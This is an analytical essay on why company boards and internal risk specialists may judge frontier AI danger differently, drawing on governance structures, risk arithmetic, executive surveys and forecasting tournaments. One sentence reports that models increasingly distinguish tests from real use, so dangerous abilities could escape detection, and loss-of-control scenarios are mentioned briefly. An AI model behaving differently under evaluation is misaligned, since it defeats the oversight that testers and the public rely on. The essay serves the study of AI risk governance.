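# Why Boards and Internal Risk Specialists Disagree About Frontier AI Danger

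## Who judges danger inside an AI company, and what they judge

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before such a company puts a new model into use, somebody has to judge how much harm it could do. Directors, who sit on the company's board, take part in that judgement. So do internal risk specialists, who are employees in legal, compliance, risk, audit, security or AI safety work whose job is to find, assess or limit harm.

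The suspicion that directors take the danger more lightly than their own specialists is hard to test. No one appears to have published a survey of the boards of frontier AI developers, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary companies and other industries. To weigh that evidence, we first need to know who the directors and specialists are and what exactly they might disagree about.

### The people

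The board sits at the top of the company. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out the main international standard for boards in its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, last revised in 2023). Under these principles, the board selects, monitors and, if necessary, replaces the chief executive. It also guides strategy and decides how much and what kinds of risk the company will take to pursue its aims. Some countries split the job between a management board of executives and a supervisory board of outsiders, often with employee representatives. Others, including the United States, have a single board on which executives and outsiders can sit together.

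Most directors do not work at the company day to day, which limits what they see. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but part-time directors depend on executives for their information. A director may never have watched a safety test. Directors mostly see summaries, which executives have usually helped prepare.

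Executives are the chief executive and the other senior managers who run the company. They see the sales forecasts, rivals' products, research schedule and test results, and they make most of the decisions. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's page on its governance, describes the usual chain of command, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, and that team hires and manages everyone else. A release decision is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model, whether for use inside the company or by customers. Executives normally make this decision unless a rule assigns it to the board.

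The standard description of the specialists' roles is the Three Lines Model, from the IIA, the international professional association of internal auditors. The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as legal compliance, information security and risk management, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit. The IIA replaced its older paper on the model in July 2026, but the new text keeps the same core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

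Company lawyers and compliance staff see contracts, complaints and letters from regulators. They can tell an executive that a plan breaks the law, but they usually cannot cancel it. The chief risk officer, where there is one, has a wider view. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this officer be responsible for the risk assessment process but own none of the risks, so that nobody both advises on a decision and makes it. Some risk officers report directly to the board, as the law requires in some regulated financial firms. Even then, the IIA warns that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, because their advice is part of how management decides.

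Internal auditors are the exception because the board hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet that person with no executive in the room. Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who reports how large the risk is, from the head of audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report. It is not the auditors' job to decide what the company releases, so their influence depends on whether directors listen to them.

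AI safety teams have no settled place in this structure. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at finding security holes, and try to break the safeguards against misuse, so they are closest to the raw evidence. Their independence varies widely, because some help build the product while others check it from outside the project. Schuett notes that a model's developers often run the tests during training themselves, and that they have strong reasons to want the model finished quickly. A separate team may test it again before release. Some developers also bring in outsiders. METR, a research organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models.

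Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign that the leading frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, but allowed that these might exist unannounced or under other names. The three lines model therefore describes a bank better than it describes an AI developer of a few years ago. This may be changing, since Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, and American law requires listed companies to have a board audit committee.

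Even a company with every one of these roles can fail to combine what they report. The IIA's board briefing *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, drawn from organisations in general and not from AI developers. Sixty per cent of the organisations had not begun to coordinate what these functions tell the board, or had only just begun, and nine per cent had a mature system. The specialists in a company may therefore not have a single view for the directors to disagree with.

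"The board" is an equally loose term, and people often use it interchangeably with "the chief executive" and "leadership". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, shows how much these can differ. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director. The president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, has the power to elect a majority of the directors. After the share sale, a company belonging to the seven founders is to hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company. Directors, executives, trustees and founders are four overlapping groups, and a newspaper might call any of them "leadership".

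Boards and chief executives can also conflict with each other. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and several of the directors then lost their own seats. Findings about chief executives therefore can't be assumed to apply to boards, and a survey of "senior leaders" may not describe either group.

### The dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. Three sorts of harm matter most for a company deciding on a release.

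Misuse is harm that somebody does on purpose with the model's help, such as fraud, a cyberattack or, at worst, an attack with a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, after testing, that a new model would give real help to a novice trying to make such a weapon. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. Loss of control can happen without any human intending harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Harm to users is the most familiar of the three, and includes cases where a model invents a fact, gives bad medical advice or writes faulty code. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness.

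Harm to users happens often enough to count, and a company can track it through complaints. The worst forms of misuse and loss of control differ from this harm and from the risks on an ordinary board agenda, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a failed project. If a project fails, the company loses the budget and perhaps some reputation. A lawyer estimating a fine can look up what other firms have paid. In an engineered epidemic, most of the victims would be strangers to the company, and there are no past cases to consult. Schuett points out that where the record is thin, developers have to rely on forecasts, and that forecasts of unprecedented events are shaky.

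Testing fills only part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in the wrong remedy and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A board deciding whether to release a model faces much the same dilemma, and waiting also costs it money.

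### Four ways to disagree

Suppose a director wants to release a model and a safety researcher does not. They could be disagreeing about at least four things, including how large the danger is. Some simple arithmetic distinguishes these possibilities.

Suppose releasing a model would earn $50 million but could cause a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 million and release looks right, but at 1% it is $100 million and release looks wrong. The tipping point is 0.5%, where the expected loss equals the $50 million gain. Both 0.1% and 1% could be called "very unlikely", so a person who works only with words like that might never notice that the decision depends on which probability is correct.

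| What the judge believes or counts | Chance | Loss counted | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance, all losses | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | +$40 million |
| Higher chance, all losses | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Low chance, graver harm | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Higher chance, company's own losses only | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | +$30 million |

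The first two rows show a disagreement over probability, and the third adds severity. Someone who accepts the low figure of 0.1% but thinks the accident would be ten times worse reaches the same answer as the person with the higher probability estimate.

In the last row, the judge accepts the pessimist's 1% chance and the full 10 billion dollars of damage but still favours release, because the judge counts only the 2 billion that would fall on the company as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. At a 1% chance, anyone who reasons this way will approve the release whenever the company would bear less than half of the damage. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so the judge would ignore any damage beyond that amount.

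This is a disagreement over whose losses count, and more safety testing will not settle it. Anyone who counts outsiders' losses should also count their gains, since a model may be worth far more to its users than the 50 million dollars they pay. Under the OECD principles, directors should act in the interest of the company and its shareholders while taking account of workers, customers and affected communities. Anthropic's directors have a broader duty because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic describes this as an obligation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. The directors still have a lot of discretion over how much weight to give each.

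The risk section of a filing for share buyers covers what could hurt their investment, so it is weak evidence of what any director believes about harm to everyone else. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as a routine matter. He may be right about the tone. Campos and colleagues would have AI developers disclose the risks to society as well as those to investors.

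The remaining factor is risk tolerance, the amount of risk a person will accept for a given benefit. Two people can agree on every number in the first row, including the expected profit of $40 million, and one can still refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. Arithmetic doesn't require anyone to decide by averages when the bad outcome could kill people or end the company. Risk also accumulates across releases. Ten releases at 0.1% each carry about a 1% chance that at least one goes wrong, so Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer uses up as it builds up a model's abilities.

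Writing down a risk tolerance helps, but less than one might hope, because a director and a risk officer could sign the same statement and still disagree about the first case that came up. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical limit of a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. If the 0.1% for the release in the first row is a yearly figure, and the limit caps how often damage of that size may happen, the release is allowed because 0.1% is less than 1%. But Campos and colleagues prefer to express tolerance as probability times severity. The limit is then $5 million a year, and the release exceeds it at $10 million.

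The four disagreements call for different remedies, and different people have the authority to settle them, so it matters which one is the real one. Under ordinary governance, the board decides how much risk the company accepts, and a specialist who would accept less has been overruled on policy. Whether the board should also decide this for harm to the public is open to dispute. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limit, as the American aviation authority does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, in 2025, no AI developer had stated its risk tolerance this explicitly, so each company was setting one by default through its choice of safeguards. By contrast, seniority gives nobody special authority over whether the probability of harm is 0.1% or 1%.

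We can therefore also tell very little from a release decision alone about how dangerous the people who made it thought the release was. They may have thought an accident was unlikely, but they could just as easily have thought it fairly likely and expected others to bear the loss.

### Two meanings of "underrate"

The claim that directors underrate risk can mean that they rate it lower than the specialists do or lower than it really is. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but evidence that directors rate risk lower than specialists do is only weak evidence that they rate it too low.

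To show that directors rate the danger lower than specialists do, a researcher has to ask both groups the same precise question at about the same time. If directors answer about losses to the company over the next year and safety staff answer about losses to the world over the next ten, their answers may differ even if they agree on the odds. A clean comparison would show that the two groups disagree, but not which is right, since the specialists might be overestimating the danger.

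Showing that directors underestimate the risk requires data on outcomes, which are scarce for rare disasters. The two estimates in the example were a 0.1% and a 1% chance of disaster per release. At 0.1%, a hundred releases would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time, and at 1%, about 37% of the time. It would take around 300 releases without a disaster before a 1% chance began to look implausible by the usual statistical standard. A director who points to a few dozen safe releases therefore has almost no evidence about which estimate is correct, though a single disaster would be far more informative.

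The evidence on accuracy therefore has to be indirect. It can come from how well people forecast questions that do get resolved, or from how well they judged milder accidents that happen often enough to be counted. Each kind of evidence needs its own argument that it also applies to catastrophes.

Either of the two meanings can also hold without the other. Directors could estimate the danger as lower than their specialists do and be closer to the truth. Or the two groups could agree and both estimate it far too low, in which case a survey comparing them would find no gap.

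## Surveys that compare directors with risk officers

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a yearly survey by North Carolina State University and Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells risk and audit services. For the 2026 edition, *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities*, 1,540 directors and executives worldwide completed an online questionnaire between early September and mid-October 2025. They came from banks, manufacturers, hospitals, energy companies, public bodies and technology firms, so the results describe organisations in general rather than AI developers.

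Each respondent rated 28 risks from 1 (no impact) to 5 (extensive impact) by how much they would affect the respondent's own organisation over the next two to three years. One of the 28 was the "emergence of new risks from implementing AI". *Near-Term Risks and Opportunities* (2025), an appendix by Protiviti and NC State University, gives the average scores by job.

### How the groups scored AI

Directors scored the AI item 2.86 on average and chief risk officers scored it 3.43, a gap of 0.57 points. This is consistent with the suspicion about directors. But risk officers might score every risk higher, so it helps to compare each group's AI score with its own average across all 28 risks. The averages, differences and ranks below are calculated from the published scores.

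| Role | People | Average over 28 risks | AI score | AI above own average | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 94 | 2.84 | 2.86 | +0.02 | 11th |
| Chief executives | 62 | 2.99 | 3.02 | +0.03 | 11th |
| Technology and information chiefs | 211 | 2.92 | 3.00 | +0.08 | 6th (tied) |
| Operating chiefs | 236 | 2.68 | 2.85 | +0.17 | 5th (tied) |
| Finance chiefs | 314 | 2.70 | 2.92 | +0.22 | 4th |
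| General counsel | 12 | 2.87 | 3.17 | +0.30 | 6th (tied) |
| Audit heads | 168 | 3.08 | 3.39 | +0.31 | 4th |
| Security chiefs | 115 | 2.64 | 2.99 | +0.35 | 3rd |
| Chief risk officers | 159 | 3.05 | 3.43 | +0.38 | 5th |

Risk officers score most risks higher than directors do. Their average over the 28 risks is about 0.21 higher, which accounts for a bit more than a third of the 0.57 gap on AI. The remaining 0.36 is extra concern about AI. That smaller figure is the fairer measure of disagreement about AI if risk officers just use the upper end of the scale more freely, but the full 0.57 is fairer if they believe their organisations are in more danger overall.

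AI was the third-highest of 28 risks for security chiefs and the eleventh for chief executives, even though the two groups' raw AI scores were almost the same, at 2.99 and 3.02. Security chiefs gave low scores to nearly everything else, so a comparison of raw AI scores without the adjustment would miss this difference.

Comparing ranks also reduces the distortion that arises when one group spreads its scores more widely than the other. Directors' averages all fall between 2.54 and 3.30, while risk officers' averages run from 2.50 to 3.69, so any risk near the top of the risk officers' list will appear to show a gap. AI still ranks fifth for risk officers and eleventh for directors, which suggests the difference isn't only due to how each group uses the scale.

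The directors' eleventh-place ranking of AI is easy to overinterpret, because AI missed their top ten by only a hundredth of a point. The tenth item, fast-moving disruptive innovation, scored 2.87. Protiviti's *Near-Term Risk Outlook*, a briefing for boards on the same survey, lists AI among the ten highest risks for executives who report to the chief executive, but not for directors. Protiviti concludes that directors and managers generally agree on the biggest risks but rank them differently. Both directors and risk officers ranked cyberattack first.

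Chief executives gave AI the same rank as directors did. Technology chiefs, who would install AI and presumably know more about it than most directors, rated it only slightly above their own average. Risk officers, security chiefs, auditors and lawyers singled AI out most, though only 12 lawyers answered. Their job is to check on others, and they belong to the second and third lines in the three lines model.

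This pattern has at least two possible explanations: specialists may see problems that directors miss, or people may give high scores to whatever they work on every day. Heads of human resources gave the shortage of talent 3.83, the highest score any group gave any risk, and gave AI 2.50. The only gaps between risk officers and directors larger than the AI gap are for third-party risk, meaning trouble caused by suppliers and partners (0.72), and regulation (0.68), both everyday work for a risk officer. Directors scored seven of the 28 risks higher than risk officers did, including access to capital and supply chains. The survey can't show which group is focusing on the right risks.

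Directors were also more hopeful about growth. Eighty-one per cent of them saw significant opportunities to increase revenue, compared with 68% of chief executives and 62% of risk officers. Protiviti and NC State University suggest that boards know less about daily operations and see summarised reports that emphasise successes. If so, some directors may rate the danger lower because they have seen less of it. But a person can expect both high revenue and high risk.

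### How far to trust the gap

Protiviti and NC State University publish averages but not how widely individual answers varied, so outsiders cannot calculate exact margins of error. The 1-to-5 scale, however, limits how large those margins can be. If answers varied as widely as possible, with every director and risk officer choosing either 1 or 5, the standard error of the gap (the typical error due to chance) would be about 0.26 points. The observed gap of 0.57 is more than twice that. With a more ordinary spread of about one point, the standard error would be about 0.13, and the gap would be more than four times as large.

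Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between directors and risk officers, but it could easily explain the differences between directors and chief executives (0.16) and between directors and the 12 general counsel (0.31).

A larger problem is that the survey does not pair directors with risk officers from the same company. Suppose everyone at banks scores AI at 3.5 and everyone at retailers scores it at 2.7, whatever their job. If four-fifths of the risk officers are at banks and the rest at retailers, and the directors are split the other way, the risk officers will average 3.34 and the directors 2.86, a gap of 0.48 points, even though no director disagrees with the risk officer at the same company.

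The example is invented, but concern about AI can differ substantially between small and large companies. For its *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report* (2025), the insurance broker WTW, also known as Willis, asked business leaders about threats to directors. In companies with revenue under $50 million, 36% of respondents called AI a very or extremely important risk, compared with 63% in companies with revenue of $5 billion or more. Chief risk officers are more common in large companies and in finance, where some regulators require them. The scores by job in the NC State and Protiviti appendix are not adjusted for company size or industry, so some of the gap between directors and risk officers may come from where the risk officers work.

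Scores by role also change quickly. Chief executives' score for the availability of talent rose from 2.97 to 3.55 in one year, a change slightly larger than the gap between directors and risk officers on AI. Risk officers' AI score rose from 3.04 to 3.43 over the same year. Across all respondents, AI rose from tenth place in Protiviti and NC State University's *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks* (2025) to sixth in the next edition. The appendix does not give directors' AI score for the earlier year, so we can't tell whether directors were falling behind or the gap had been there all along.

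The 94 people listed as board members are only those who gave that as their position, but Protiviti and NC State University note that many of the executives who answered, particularly the chief executives, probably sit on boards too.

For frontier AI, the survey's most serious limitation is the wording of the question. A hospital director asked about risks from implementing AI is likely to think of a faulty diagnosis tool, a leak of patient data or an expensive system that never works. The question is about the impact on the respondent's organisation, so an epidemic that somebody engineered with a model's help would count only as far as it hurt the hospital. A score of 3 also does not measure probability. The release decision worked through earlier depended on whether the chance of disaster was 0.1% or 1%, and two people holding those views could easily circle the same number. The survey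 is decent evidence that directors and specialists rank ordinary AI risks differently, but it does not show how they would rank the dangers of a frontier model.

### Surveys by an insurance broker and a consultancy

Two other surveys often come up when people discuss boards and AI. Each asks about something slightly different from danger.

WTW, which arranges liability insurance for directors, runs its survey with a law firm (Clyde & Co in 2025, Reed Smith in 2026). Respondents rate how important each of 30 risks is, financially or reputationally, for an organisation's directors and officers. In 2025, 51% rated AI very or extremely important, which ranked it 21st. Only 11% placed AI among the three board topics most material to the business, and 5% placed it among the three that took up the most board time.

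The share of respondents calling AI very or extremely important rose to 56% in the 2026 survey (71% in North America), according to the trade publication Global Reinsurance. The share agreeing that their fellow directors had the skills and knowledge to oversee AI rose only slightly, from 48% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The 2025 figure was the lowest for any of 12 subjects.

These numbers suggest that many people in and around boardrooms doubt that boards are ready for AI, but they can't show a gap between directors and specialists, because WTW pools the groups. According to WTW's *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report* (2026), the survey covered directors, officers and risk managers together. The invitation published by Reed Smith, *What risks are keeping boards up at night?*, also welcomed in-house lawyers and encouraged several people from the same company to answer. WTW may therefore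 have answers from a director and a risk manager at the same firm, which a proper comparison needs, but the published results do not separate them.

A high score in this survey also doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent wants more caution. When WTW asked in 2026 what worried people about AI, 50% named errors and misinformation, 40% named fraud, and 38% named a strategic failure to adopt it. Someone in the last group may rate AI as an extremely important risk and still want the company to use more AI sooner.

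Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors for *Split Decisions* (2026). Their companies had at least $100 million in yearly revenue. About 60% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing the company's shift to AI, and more than a third said their boards overestimated how much human work AI could replace. Three-quarters of the directors thought they understood AI at least as well as their peers did.

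BCG's survey is useful because it separates directors from chief executives, who are usually grouped together as "leadership". In these companies, the board seems to be the side pushing for a faster rollout. BCG also found that directors who were less sure of their knowledge were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. But the survey included no risk officers, and BCG did not ask directors or chief executives how dangerous they thought AI was. A director may want a faster rollout because they think the danger is small, or because they think falling behind a competitor would be worse. Even the claim that boards are rushing rests on answers to different questions, since BCG asked chief executives whether their boards were going too fast and asked directors what they thought of the company's pace.

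### What the auditors' interviews found

The OnRisk reports from the IIA, the internal auditors' association, came closer to the right comparison. The first, *OnRisk 2020*, drew on 90 interviews held in June 2019 with directors, executives and heads of internal audit in North America. Each person rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they knew about each of 11 risks and how capable their organisation was of handling it. The IIA then compared the share of each group that gave a 6 or a 7.

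Directors rated their organisation's capability higher than executives did on all 11 risks. The IIA concluded that boards were overconfident. The data did not support the explanation that directors gave higher ratings because they knew less. The IIA suspected that executives were not passing on their doubts, or that directors were not questioning what they heard.

Calling directors "overconfident" goes further than the evidence. The interviews show that directors were more confident than executives, but nobody checked either group's ratings against what later happened. The IIA also applied the word to its own profession. On cybersecurity, directors and executives roughly agreed about their organisation's capability, while audit heads were more optimistic. The IIA guessed that the audit heads had relied too readily on assurances from the technology staff.

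A capability rating also differs from a risk rating. The IIA distinguishes inherent risk, the danger before any safeguards are in place, from residual risk, the danger that remains afterward. A director and a safety researcher could agree that a model without safeguards would help somebody build a weapon, and still disagree about releasing it because the director trusts the safeguards more. If a survey question uses only the word "risk", respondents must each decide which kind to rate.

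A year later, directors and executives gave much closer ratings of capability, and the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2020), a newsletter for boards, reported that the overconfidence appeared to have eased. The IIA thought the COVID-19 pandemic had led companies to reassess their risks and discuss them more often. Internal Auditor's *New IIA Report Yields Valuable Clues on Risks for 2021* reported that directors largely agreed with audit heads, who are internal risk specialists, on how relevant each risk was to the organisation, while executives gave lower ratings.

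Part of the change may be chance. The IIA interviewed 30 directors, 30 executives and 30 audit heads for the 2022 edition, according to its *Survey Confidence Shaky Among Risk Management Leaders*. With groups of 30, two percentages have to differ by about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Finding the same pattern across all 11 risks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated every risk, and a few optimistic directors would raise all the scores.

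The 90 people in the 2022 edition came from 90 different organisations, so that study did not pair colleagues. The first report had urged every organisation to make the paired comparison itself, by comparing the views of its own board, executives and auditors. Any company that did so would have learned more about its own directors than it could from the published studies.

### When directors worry more than security chiefs

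Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because they are technical, directors depend on specialists to understand them, and those specialists have an obvious reason to stress the danger. If directors always took technical threats more lightly than risk officers do, surveys about cyberattacks should show the difference.

*Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the security company Proofpoint and researchers at MIT, draws on a survey of 600 directors at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Sixty-five per cent felt that their organisation was at risk of a material cyberattack in the next 12 months, compared with 48% of security chiefs when Proofpoint asked them the same question earlier that year. Twenty-three per cent of directors thought an attack very likely, as did 14% of security chiefs. The gap was wider in financial services, where 73% of directors and 45% of security chiefs felt at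 risk.

By 2023 most of the gap had closed because security chiefs had become more worried. Proofpoint (2023) found that 73% of directors felt at risk, and Proofpoint's *2023 Voice of the CISO* (2023) put the figure for security chiefs at 68%. In Britain, however, the gap widened. Proofpoint's announcement of the British results (2023) reported that only 44% of directors there felt at risk, down from 76% the year before. The figure for British security chiefs was 84%.

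A fall of 32 points in one year is unlikely to reflect a real change in what British directors think. Proofpoint surveyed a little over 50 directors in each country, so the fall may simply come from surveying different people. The directors' and security chiefs' surveys also covered different kinds of company. The security chiefs' survey included organisations with as few as 200 employees and took place a few months earlier. A British security chief at a small firm and a British director at a multinational may disagree because each is right about their own company.

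Comparing surveys from different years can exaggerate the gap between directors and security chiefs. The 2023 report on security chiefs describes directors as much more confident, because 61% of security chiefs thought their organisation unprepared for a targeted attack and only 47% of directors did, a gap of 14 points. But the directors' figure came from 2022, when 50% of security chiefs gave the same answer. When Proofpoint asked directors again in June 2023, 53% felt unprepared. The same-year gap was 3 points in 2022 and 8 points in 2023.

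Directors did seem more confident in their safeguards. In 2023, 75% of directors believed their organisation's data was adequately protected, compared with 60% of security chiefs. This resembles the first OnRisk result, in which directors had more faith than executives in their organisation's ability to cope. It suggests that directors may accept that a threat is real but overrate the defences against it. Britain is again an exception, with 56% of directors trusting their data protection, compared with 73% of security chiefs.

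Proofpoint's question about AI does not show whether directors and security chiefs disagree, because the figures for the two groups come from different years. In 2023, 59% of directors called generative AI a security risk to their organisation. Proofpoint (2026) reports that 78% of security chiefs now do, up 18 points in a year. Over the same year, the share of security chiefs expecting a material attack fell from 76% to 61%. Because their answers can change this much in 12 months, a meaningful comparison requires surveying both groups at the same time.

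These counterexamples show that directors do not always rate technical danger lower than specialists do, but they are consistent with the gap over AI that NC State and Protiviti found. By 2022, large organisations had faced years of publicised cyberattacks, and directors may have learned from the news to take them seriously. Directors of AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes to learn from.

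The surveys' sponsors all have a reason to publicise a "disconnect", though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. Protiviti, BCG and Proofpoint sell services to companies that decide they have a problem, WTW arranges insurance for worried directors, and the IIA represents internal auditors, who tell boards what executives may have left out. Proofpoint, for example, called it worrying one year that directors saw more danger than security chiefs did. The next year directors saw less danger than security chiefs, and Proofpoint called them too optimistic.

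### A test for AI developers

A useful study would compare directors with risk specialists at the same AI developer. Each director, senior executive and internal risk specialist would answer the same questions about the same model in the same week, before discussing them with each other. The researchers would record who held more than one role, since a chief executive who is also a director belongs to both groups.

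The questions would need to describe events precisely enough that everyone has the same thing in mind. A better question than "How serious is misuse risk?" would be "If we release this model next month with the planned safeguards, what is the probability that somebody uses it within a year to cause at least $500 million in damage?" Researchers would compare the answers as ratios, because 0.1% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart but differ tenfold. Asking again with the safeguards removed would show whether the groups disagree about the model or about the safeguards.

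Separate questions would cover how severe the harm could be, whose losses count, and how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, a director who accepts more danger could be mistaken for one who underestimates it.

Researchers could also test how much of the gap comes from missing information. Each director would read the full test results before answering a random half of the questions, and only the usual board summary before answering the rest. If directors' answers were closer to the specialists' after they read the full results, some of the gap would come from what the summary leaves out. Researchers could also ask directors to guess what their safety staff had answered. This would help distinguish directors who have heard the staff's warning and still disagree from those who may not have heard it.

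To show which group is more accurate, the study would also need some questions whose answers will be known within months, such as whether outside testers will break a particular safeguard by a given date.

A survey can be informative even though there are few frontier developers. If six companies took part, each company's directors could be compared with its own specialists. If directors were equally likely to rate the danger lower or higher than the specialists at each company, the chance that they would rate it lower at all six is one in 64. Six companies would also be a large share of the frontier industry, so researchers would have to guess less about the firms left out.

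Getting directors to take part would be harder. A director who writes down a 2% chance of disaster and then votes for release has created evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer could use in court. An outside researcher could collect the answers anonymously and publish only the differences between directors' and risk officers' estimates, although on a board of seven even those might identify someone. A developer could also run the survey privately with its own board before its next major release.

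## Forecasts of AI danger and their accuracy

The surveys can't show whether directors or risk specialists are closer to the truth about AI, and no one appears to have compared both groups' forecasts of AI danger with what happened. Executives are often far too certain of their financial forecasts, which can be checked against results, but predicting stock returns is very different from predicting an engineered epidemic.

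The closest evidence comes from a tournament that compared forecasts by AI specialists and skilled generalists. The generalists are an imperfect proxy for a board. They should be better forecasters than most directors, because the organisers chose them for their past accuracy and companies don't choose directors that way.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) lists the participants as 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

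Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons. The institute paid prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It could not pay for accuracy about the year 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more for coming close.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

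| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction by 2030, the specialists' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters', though both groups thought extinction by then was very unlikely.

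*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of debate, even though participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, recruited because they disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

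Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well. Nor does lack of effort, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

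People who gave low estimates of the danger still took it seriously. In 2022, the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various catastrophic risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. In the terms used earlier, these people combined a low risk rating with a low risk tolerance.

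### What the first scores showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Both the specialists and the generalist superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four of the questions were about tests of AI ability: three standard benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The specialists had given the results that AI systems later achieved an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The Olympiad surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the specialists had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

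These four results support the specialists, but less strongly than four independent successes would. All four came from the same burst of progress in language models, so anyone who failed to predict one would probably have failed to predict the others.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than simply predicting no change. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. AI and hydrogen have different specialists, so the hydrogen error is weak evidence about the AI experts. But it suggests that experts in a technology may tend to expect too much of it, and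 that AI happened to advance faster than even its experts expected.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between how accurately people had forecast the short-run questions and how worried they were about the long run. The views of the most accurate quarter of participants therefore can't show whether the worried specialists or the calmer generalists are right.

Reciprocal scoring offered weak evidence for the sceptics, since participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the five AI specialists who scored best on this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI specialists overall. But five people is a very small sample, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members talk to each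 other a lot, and predicting each other's views is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when their forecasts are too distant to be checked. That may be true, but someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable systems would also make ordinary near-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones, even without bias.

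### From capability to catastrophe

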